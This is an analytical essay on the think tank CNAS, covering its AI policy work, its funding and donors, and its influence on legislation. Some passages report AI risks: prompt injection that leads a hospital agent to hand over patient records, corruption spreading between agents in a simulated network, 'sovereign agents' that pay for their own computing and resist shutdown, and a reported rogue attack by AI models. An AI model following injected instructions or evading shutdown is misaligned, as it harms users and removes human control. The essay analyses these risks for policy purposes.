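The nine recommendations would do little to slow companies down. Only whistleblower protection and the plan for mandatory testing might bind developers, and the testing plan would take effect only if voluntary cooperation failed. None of the recommendations would let the government stop the release of a model that failed a test.

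### Do racing and safety conflict?

Some critics think even modest safety rules would make America lose its lead. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, told the United Nations in September 2025 that broad overregulation stifles innovation and makes tyranny more likely. Egan and colleagues accept much of this argument and cite the European Union as a warning. Its share of notable AI models fell from just under 20 percent in 2021 to 5.2 percent in 2024, and the International Monetary Fund estimates that the EU's AI Act could cut productivity gains from AI by 15 percent.

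The fall in Europe's share is weak evidence against AI rules, because the AI Act entered into force only in August 2024. Older laws, such as the EU's data protection rules, may have contributed, but higher American salaries also contributed by drawing researchers away. Egan and colleagues concede that regulation alone does not decide who leads in AI.

They also say that federal inaction has drawbacks. By some counts, American states considered up to 700 AI bills in 2024, though critics say that figure relies on a very broad definition of an AI bill. In September 2025 California required frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. If each state writes its own rules, startups could face more paperwork than under one federal law. But the authors oppose simply blocking state laws, since that would leave no rules at all. Their best argument to companies that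 want less regulation is that the alternative to a federal rule may be dozens of state ones.

Other critics say that treating AI as a race is itself dangerous, because each competitor has a reason to skip precautions. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers commissioned with RAND, examines whether the competition is the greatest risk. In *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change* (2026), Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues dismiss warnings of an imminent AGI apocalypse but call the reckless race to build AGI a bigger threat.

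Egan and colleagues accept the main premise of this objection. They expect competition between laboratories, and between America and China, to make companies less open and weaken their safeguards. Company leaders have begun to worry about the pace too, and in September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies made commitments in response. The Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) assessed those commitments. Unless governments enforce them, such promises have the same weakness as the earlier voluntary frameworks.

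Much depends on the size of the American lead and how America uses it. A long lead could allow time for caution, since a laboratory that is two years ahead can spend six months on testing and stay in front, while one that is only three months ahead would fall behind. Supporters of chip controls can argue for lengthening the lead on these grounds. Critics can reply that companies tend to use a lead to go faster, and Google's late safety documents are a small example of competition weakening precautions.

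The race also affects diplomacy. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) summarizes a discussion between Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, who disagree about how soon AI will surpass human experts at everything. Erdil puts the chance of this happening before 2029 at about 20 percent, and Kokotajlo puts it at more than 50 percent. In Patel's summary, anyone who thinks the world will need a treaty on superintelligence should stop antagonizing China now.

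CNAS authors have argued for both competition and cooperation. One commentary that CNAS lists under its AI project holds that America needs Chinese cooperation to keep its lead. The August 2026 report *Superpowers and AGI* tries to combine the two. It advises Washington to open diplomatic channels with Beijing about AGI and to keep American technology from helping Chinese AI. It also recommends an exercise on when the United States might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and preparations to steal the technology if China gets it first. The report says policymakers will have to manage the tension between rivalry and coordination because they cannot remove it. That is probably true, but publishing these recommendations makes the talks harder, because a Chinese official who read them would have good reason to doubt American intentions.

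### How much AGI would change

CNAS authors disagree about AGI. *Promethean Rivalry*, from April 2025, compares AI to nuclear weapons, which transformed the politics of the twentieth century. A commentary for The Center Square, which CNAS (2025) posted that July, argued that the laboratories' own publicity makes AGI seem imminent and brings them more users, data and revenue. It said that people lacked a careful strategy for adopting the AI that already existed. In December CNAS (2025) posted a commentary for The Dispatch that urged humility because "no one knows whether AGI is possible".

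*Superpowers and AGI* avoids that dispute by assuming that AGI is close or already exists. It then asks what a country would gain from it, and finds that geopolitical dominance would not follow automatically. AGI would have to do specific valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives, and a government would have to turn that into wealth or military strength. Sometimes the conversion might fail. The report names five ways in which AGI could shift power between the two countries:

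- economic growth;
- influence over the world's information;
- new military capabilities;
- large-scale misalignment or loss of control;
- political effects at home and abroad.

This list puts loss of control beside ordinary instruments of power. The economic and military mechanisms may let one country gain at the other's expense, but both could lose if people lose control of a powerful system, a point the 2018 report had made about accidents in general. This shared risk is the best argument for talking to Beijing while competing with it.

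The report also questions whether China is racing to build AGI, as many Americans imagine. AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but it does not guide Chinese AI developers as it does Silicon Valley, and it might never do so. If that is right, a policy built on beating China to AGI could push China to try harder to build it.

Scharre returned to the subject in *The AGI Moment*, which CNAS published on 21 September 2026. He observes that general-purpose AI keeps moving toward human-level performance, but says that what the age of AI means "is not yet clear". In an interview with the Carnegie Council, he and his host also cautioned against applying Cold War ideas about arms races and deterrence to AI.

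CNAS publications also differ on how to approach AI catastrophe. *Catalyzing Crisis*, a 2024 report, addressed the fear and excitement that followed ChatGPT. "To Avoid AI Catastrophes, We Must Think Smaller", a CNAS commentary, points to tools that already threaten people's health and argues from present incidents instead of long-term projections. The two approaches compete for officials' time and money, but they need not conflict, since a system for reporting small failures would also help reveal large ones.

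### Agents without an owner

Since early 2026, the most specific CNAS warnings have been about AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with little human supervision. In March, *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents* (Hayum, Egan and Withers, 2026) responded to CAISI's request for advice on making agents secure.

They see trust as the central problem. Programmers can read and correct the instructions that ordinary software follows, but an agent chooses its actions using billions of learned parameters that nobody can inspect in the same way. If it makes a mistake, engineers may not find the cause, and retraining does not prove that they have fixed it. A company that uses an agent therefore has to trust the agent's judgment as well as its code.

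Attackers can exploit this by hiding instructions in something the agent reads, such as a web page or an email. Hayum and colleagues give the example of an attacker directing a hospital's agent to hand over patients' records. They want organizations to limit what each agent can reach, isolate it from sensitive systems and keep logs that nobody can alter. They also want a person to approve any action that is hard or impossible to undo. These measures are ordinary good practice in computer security, but each approval takes up some of the time the agent was supposed to save.

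Groups of agents bring further problems. Hayum and colleagues describe an experiment by Gu and colleagues in which one corrupted agent corrupted others through conversation. After 27 to 31 rounds of random one-to-one exchanges, the corruption had reached every agent in a simulated network of a million. This was close to the fastest possible spread, since the number of corrupted agents could at most double each round and would have needed 20 rounds to reach a million. Real networks are less uniform, as Hayum and colleagues note, so the experiment is better evidence that corruption can spread this way than of how fast it would. They asked CAISI to study the problem under realistic conditions and to help develop a standard way for agents to prove who made them.

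Hayum and colleagues also looked further ahead, to "cyberautonomy", an agent's ability to keep operating without any person in charge of it. Such an agent would have to pay for its own computing and resist attempts to shut it down. They thought the minimum abilities needed for this were "not far off", and pointed out that some people were already building platforms for this purpose. They recommended that CAISI determine which abilities would mark the threshold for cyberautonomy and watch how agents behave on those platforms.

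By late October this idea had become its own CNAS report, *Sovereign Agents: The Pathway to Irreversible Loss of Control*. Hermes (2026), in *Guilty On Two Counts*, a blog post about the report, names the same three authors and quotes their forecast: "If sovereign agents are not already possible, they will be soon." Euronews' *Beyond rogue AI, new 'sovereign agents' could evade every kill switch* (2026) reported that, unlike earlier fears, the concern is less that an agent misbehaves during a task than that it never stops.

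The report appeared when many people were already worried. Hattiangadi and colleagues recount that in July 2026 OpenAI's models had reportedly "gone rogue" and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident is evidence that agents can do damage their developers did not intend, but it is weaker evidence for sovereign agents, which would also have to support themselves for months or years.

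On 30 September, CNAS defense experts Josh Wallin and Carlton Haelig published *Behind the Front Line*, on near-term opportunities to use agents across the Pentagon. Such uses are compatible with their colleagues' warnings, because an agent with a narrow task and a responsible officer is very different from one with no owner. But the armed forces would need the same access limits and human approval that Hayum and colleagues recommended to everyone else.

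Whether a loss of control would be irreversible depends partly on computing hardware. Even an agent with no owner needs chips to run on and some way to pay for them, so a hosting company or a bank could cut it off. They would first have to recognize it, and companies in several countries might have to act together. If the agent used an open-weight model, the model's developer could do little, since it cannot switch off copies that other people have downloaded. The proposed identity standard would help by letting hosting companies treat agents of unknown origin with more suspicion.

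## Funding, independence and influence on government

The foundation Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, pays for a large part of CNAS's work on AI risk. It advises the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, on giving away their fortune. Its first AI grants to CNAS were small. In October 2020 it recommended $116,744 for Scharre's work on AI and security. Another grant, of $101,187, paid for a working group on reducing the risks of military AI, made up of American, Russian, Chinese and European experts.

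The later grants were far larger. *Center for a New American Security — Work on AI Governance*, a page from the couple's foundation, Good Ventures, lists $5,149,398 over three years from July 2022. Good Ventures' *Showing grants tagged "Potential Risks from Advanced AI"* lists a grant of $8,324,325 in June 2025 for the AI Security and Stability Program. Good Ventures says this grant runs for three years, which averages nearly $2.8 million a year.

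By comparison, the whole Technology and National Security Program spent $1.8 million in the year to September 2024, according to Impala's *Center for a New American Security Inc*, a summary of CNAS's tax filing. Several CNAS programs have shared the foundation's money, so the two figures don't cover quite the same work. But if the foundation stopped funding it, CNAS would probably have to find another large donor or drop much of its AI research.

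### Budget and donors

CNAS took in $13.6 million and spent $11.6 million in the year to September 2019, during which Fontaine became chief executive. In the year to September 2024 it took in $14.1 million and spent $13.8 million, according to the tax filings in ProPublica's *Center For New American Security Inc*. Consumer prices rose by more than a fifth over those five years, so CNAS was spending slightly less in real terms, even though its AI work had grown.

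CNAS's revenue was highest in 2022, at $18.7 million. Much of that probably came from the first large Open Philanthropy grant, since charities often record a multi-year grant all at once. Net assets rose from $8.9 million in 2019 to $24.6 million in 2024, enough to cover about 21 months of spending, though donors have probably reserved some of that money for particular projects.

CNAS publishes its donors in bands. The table gives the main ones for the year to September 2024.

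| Kind of donor | $500,000 and above | $100,000 to $499,999 |
|---|---|---|
| Foundations | Carnegie Corporation, Heinz Trust, Open Philanthropy, Smith Richardson Foundation | Roche Family Foundation, Talpins Foundation |
| Defense contractors | Northrop Grumman | Boeing, Booz Allen Hamilton, Leidos, Leonardo, Lockheed Martin, RTX |
| Technology companies | Amazon, Microsoft | Cisco, Google, Meta, Nvidia, Qualcomm |
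| Governments | US Defense Threat Reduction Agency | Other US defense and energy offices, Japan's embassy, Taiwan's office in Washington |

Technology companies probably give CNAS more than contractors do, though critics have focused on the contractors. Twelve technology donors, including Amazon and Scale AI, gave at least $1.9 million that year, counting only the bottom of each donation band. By a similar method, the Quincy Institute's *Think Tank Funding Tracker Provides Insight into Cheerleading of Iran War* (2026) puts the contractors' total for 2024 at $1.42 million, about a tenth of CNAS's revenue. Among think tanks that disclose their donors, only the Atlantic Council received more from contractors.

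At least 11 of the 15 outside directors in CNAS's 2024 filing are also named on that year's donor list. American charities often expect their directors to give, so the overlap does not suggest wrongdoing, but these donors have a vote on who runs CNAS.

### The conflict-of-interest charge

In February 2021, as CNAS alumni were joining the Biden administration, the watchdog group Revolving Door Project published a report on CNAS by Brett Heinz and Erica Jung. They found 29 defense companies among CNAS's donors, with Northrop Grumman the largest by far, as Heinz wrote in *American primacy on the menu for big industry donors at CNAS* (Responsible Statecraft, 2021).

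In 2018 a CNAS report recommended that the Air Force buy another 50 to 75 B-21 bombers, which Northrop Grumman makes. Revolving Door Project's *New Report Finds "Serious Conflicts Of Interest"* (2021) values those sales at $33 billion to $49 billion and notes that the CNAS report did not mention the company's donations to CNAS. The Air Force also wanted more bombers that year, so the recommendation was not unusual, but the missing disclosure is harder to defend. In 2009, when the Senate was considering Kurt Campbell for office, he said that no CNAS publication ever touched on anything its corporate donors worked on.

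In the other example, the United Arab Emirates paid CNAS $250,000 in 2016 for a private study of the Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal agreement among governments that had made it hard for the Emirates to import armed drones. Michèle Flournoy, then chief executive, sent the Emirati ambassador the proposal and asked "whether this is what you had in mind". With the embassy's approval, CNAS later published some of the findings in a report that urged Washington to loosen its limits on drone exports. According to the Revolving Door Project, that report did not disclose the payment either. Fontaine was CNAS's president at the time, though not yet its chief executive.

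The Quincy Institute, a think tank that campaigns against what it considers a militarized foreign policy, extended the charge to think tanks in general. In *Big Ideas and Big Money*, Freeman and Cleveland-Stout (2025) counted at least $6.6 million from large Pentagon contractors to CNAS between 2019 and 2023, again second to the Atlantic Council. But they gave CNAS four stars out of five for transparency, the same score as Quincy, while 18 of the 50 think tanks they studied disclosed almost nothing. Their tracker counts contractors and governments but leaves out foundations and most technology companies, so it misses the donors who matter most to CNAS's AI work.

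CNAS replied to Heinz that it takes no institutional positions and applies its independence policy to all research. Under its published rules, CNAS accepts each gift on the written condition that it keeps full control of anything the gift funds. It refuses anonymous gifts, with occasional exceptions for individuals, and lists its donors every year.

CNAS discloses more about its donors than most of its rivals do. But its donor list doesn't connect donors to projects, so readers have to match reports with donors themselves. The Intercept (2021) asked which CNAS projects the Defense Department was supporting and got no answer. A one-sentence funding disclosure in the bomber report would have addressed most of the complaint.

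### What donors get

Critics claim that donors choose the center's topics, change its conclusions and buy access. The evidence differs greatly from claim to claim.

Donors influence the choice of topics. Under its own rules, CNAS promises to use their money "in accordance with their wishes", and many grants are for a specific subject. In June 2024 the Carnegie Corporation funded a two-year CNAS project on quantum technology, AI and competition with China, including unofficial talks with Chinese and Russian experts on military AI. Founders Pledge's *Center for a New American Security's project on threat detection and response* describes a $156,770 grant to improve how the government detects and responds to threats from advanced AI. Somebody who thinks the government should leave AI alone is unlikely to win that grant. By funding people who already agree with them, donors can affect what a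 think tank concludes without asking anyone to change what they write.

There is much less evidence that donors change conclusions after the work begins. Freeman and Cleveland-Stout rely on a study by Kjølv Egeland and Benoît Pelopidas, who interviewed dozens of think tank staff and grant managers. One grant manager told them that a "very disloyal" recipient knows it might not get funded again. That is a believable account of self-censorship, but the study was about nuclear weapons policy in general. The closest evidence for CNAS is the Emirati study, where the emails show that a client approved a proposal but don't show that an author reversed a finding.

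Some evidence suggests that CNAS's work on AI is independent of its donors. Nvidia gave CNAS between $100,000 and $249,999 in a year when CNAS authors were arguing for tighter limits on the company's sales. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* criticized Google, a larger donor, for its late safety documents. These are real signs of independence, but Nvidia's gift was less than 2 percent of CNAS's revenue, so CNAS had little money to lose by offending it. Open Philanthropy's latest grant is worth about a fifth of CNAS's revenue per year. Open Philanthropy does not seem to demand agreement, since CNAS has published commentaries that make light of imminent AGI and long-term projections of catastrophe, which the funder takes seriously. A long CNAS report concluding that AI risk had received too much attention would be stronger evidence of independence, but its AI project has produced nothing like that.

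CNAS itself advertises the access it gives corporate partners. It offers them private seminars with national security leaders, monthly conference calls and briefings on particular issues, and tells them that they can "shape strategic policy conversations". A company can get some of this access by hiring lobbyists, who have to register, unlike guests at a think tank's seminars.

### Fontaine and Anthropic

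Besides donations, CNAS has a tie to the AI industry through Fontaine. In June 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, appointed him to its Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trustees have no financial stake in the company. Their job is to protect its stated public mission, and their main power is to choose a growing share of its board, eventually a majority. That power has mattered more since November 2026, when Anthropic began selling shares to the public and took on thousands of new owners who want a return.

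There are good reasons to want a national security expert in that role, and a trustee without shares gains nothing directly from a higher share price. But a trustee has a duty to one company in an industry that his think tank studies. Anthropic, like many CNAS authors, has supported strict chip controls. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, published five months after the appointment, also presents the company favorably for its work with the government on nuclear secrets. That example is fair, but readers should know of the connection when they judge it.

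Anthropic is not on CNAS's 2024 donor list, although Amazon and Google, two of its largest investors, are. CNAS's published donor guidelines cover gifts, editorial control and political campaigns, but have no rule on outside positions held by staff, such as the trust appointment. CNAS could fix this by disclosing the appointment in every publication that discusses Anthropic or rules for frontier AI.

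### How to judge influence

CNAS's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that Republican and Democratic leaders have acted on its work. To check a claim like that, it helps to separate four kinds of evidence, from the weakest to the strongest:

1. **Access:** officials hire CNAS people, meet them or invite them to testify.
2. **Shared ideas:** the government does something that CNAS authors had proposed.
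3. **Matching text:** a law or rule repeats details that are peculiar to a CNAS proposal.
4. **Proof of cause:** documents or participants show that the government would have acted differently without CNAS.

CNAS has plenty of access to government. It boasts of having "launched experts into government", and it builds ties with people early in their careers. Four alumni of its leadership fellowship have served in the House, two from each party, including Mike Gallagher, who chaired the House committee on competition with China. In November 2025 CNAS added an AI Policy Leadership Network.

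It is hard to tell how much CNAS's testimony influences Congress. In 2015 a CNAS report argued for ending the ban on American crude oil exports. Flournoy made the same case to the Senate Banking Committee two months later, and Congress lifted the ban that December. But BP, Chevron, ExxonMobil and Shell, all CNAS donors, were also lobbying Congress on the ban.

### Trump, Biden and Trump again

Robert Work was CNAS's main link to government on AI during Trump's first term. He co-chaired CNAS's AI task force while serving as vice chair of the national commission on AI that Congress had created. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google and later a CNAS donor, chaired the commission. In 2021 the commission proposed raising civilian AI research spending to $32 billion a year by 2026. CNAS had proposed $25 billion by 2025, and neither figure became policy. The proposals were similar, but the commission's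 interim report came out before CNAS's blueprint, so Work may have carried ideas from the commission to CNAS as easily as the other way around.

Under Biden, people from CNAS held much higher posts. Campbell ran Asia policy at the White House and then became deputy secretary of state. Avril Haines, a CNAS director, became director of national intelligence, and Ely Ratner, its executive vice president, took charge of Asia policy at the Pentagon. Nuland returned to the State Department. Heinz counted at least 16 former CNAS affiliates in the administration by February 2021.

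The October 2022 controls on chipmaking machines resemble CNAS's 2019 blueprint, but the controls on finished AI chips do not. CSET at Georgetown had worked on chip controls in more depth, and its founding director, Jason Matheny, had joined the White House in 2021. Campbell had also been designing Asia policy since the Obama years. A president may hire such people because they already agree with him. This is good evidence of access and fair evidence of shared ideas, but it does not show that CNAS changed policy.

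The best-placed CNAS alumnus in Trump's second term is Elbridge Colby, who led its Defense Program until 2019 and became the Pentagon's policy chief in April 2025. He has long argued, as Blackwill and Fontaine do in *Lost Decade*, that American forces should concentrate on Asia. His appointment did not keep Washington focused there. The United States went to war with Iran in February 2026, and by October CNAS's Carlton Haelig was writing about the war's heavy toll on the American stock of munitions.

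CNAS's access to government has become less secure. A Defense Department memo barred service members from fellowships at CNAS and other institutions starting in September 2026, which threatens the military part of its network. Nathaniel Fick, a former Biden official, returned to CNAS in 2026, and Anne Neuberger, who handled cyber and emerging technology at the Biden White House, joined the board. They bring recent government experience, but they also make CNAS look more Democratic to a Republican administration.

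### Location verification, from report to bill

The Chip Security Act is the best case for CNAS's influence on AI law. In January 2024 the CNAS paper *Secure, Governable Chips* argued for building enforcement into chips. In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced the bill, and Representatives Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat, led a version in the House. The bill would require location verification on controlled AI chips within 180 days of becoming law, make exporters report chips that turn up in the wrong place, and have the Commerce Department study further safeguards. That July the White House also told agencies, in its AI Action Plan, to explore location verification.

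The idea moved from a think tank report to a bill with support from both parties in 16 months, though the details differ. Aarne, Fist and Withers wanted government agencies to lead the work and expected it to take at least 18 months, while Cotton's bill puts the duty on companies and gives them six months. Grunewald and Fist's smuggling paper is closer to the bill, but it appeared in June 2025, after Cotton had introduced the bill.

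CNAS was also far from alone in working on the idea. Aarne and Grunewald worked at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, which published its own study of location verification in 2024. RAND was studying controls built into chips, Americans for Responsible Innovation lobbied for the bill, and Foster, a physicist, had his own long-standing interest in the technology. Open Philanthropy had funded CNAS, CSET and RAND, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Open Philanthropy may deserve as much credit as any one think tank for making the idea respectable in Washington.

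The Chip Security Act was still a bill in early December 2026. Nvidia had built its own optional location check in late 2025. The bill shares ideas and a little wording with CNAS's work. Proving that CNAS influenced the bill would take evidence such as a draft from Cotton's office with CNAS's comments, or a staff member's account of where the 180-day rule came from.

### When Washington does the opposite

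Chip sales to China show the limits of CNAS's influence. CNAS authors argued in *The Wall Street Journal* in 2025 that selling China better chips was self-defeating, but that December Trump approved sales of Nvidia's H200. CNAS had experts, published research, allies in Congress and one of its former program directors at the Pentagon, but Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had direct access to the president. A good argument from a think tank may have little effect when a company with so much at stake opposes it.

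The authors may still have helped to keep even better chips off the list, or given Congress arguments for its own bills. But such effects are nearly impossible to check, and a think tank could claim them whatever the government decided, even when it rejected their advice.

After Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, CNAS published Fontaine's "National Security Agenda in the New Congress: A 10-Item To-Do List". He warns that divided government makes stalemate a real prospect, since Trump will still be president when the new majorities take over in January. Any item that needs a new law will therefore need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto. This attempt to influence government is at least easy to check, because Fontaine published the list before the new Congress met and nobody can add successes to it afterward.
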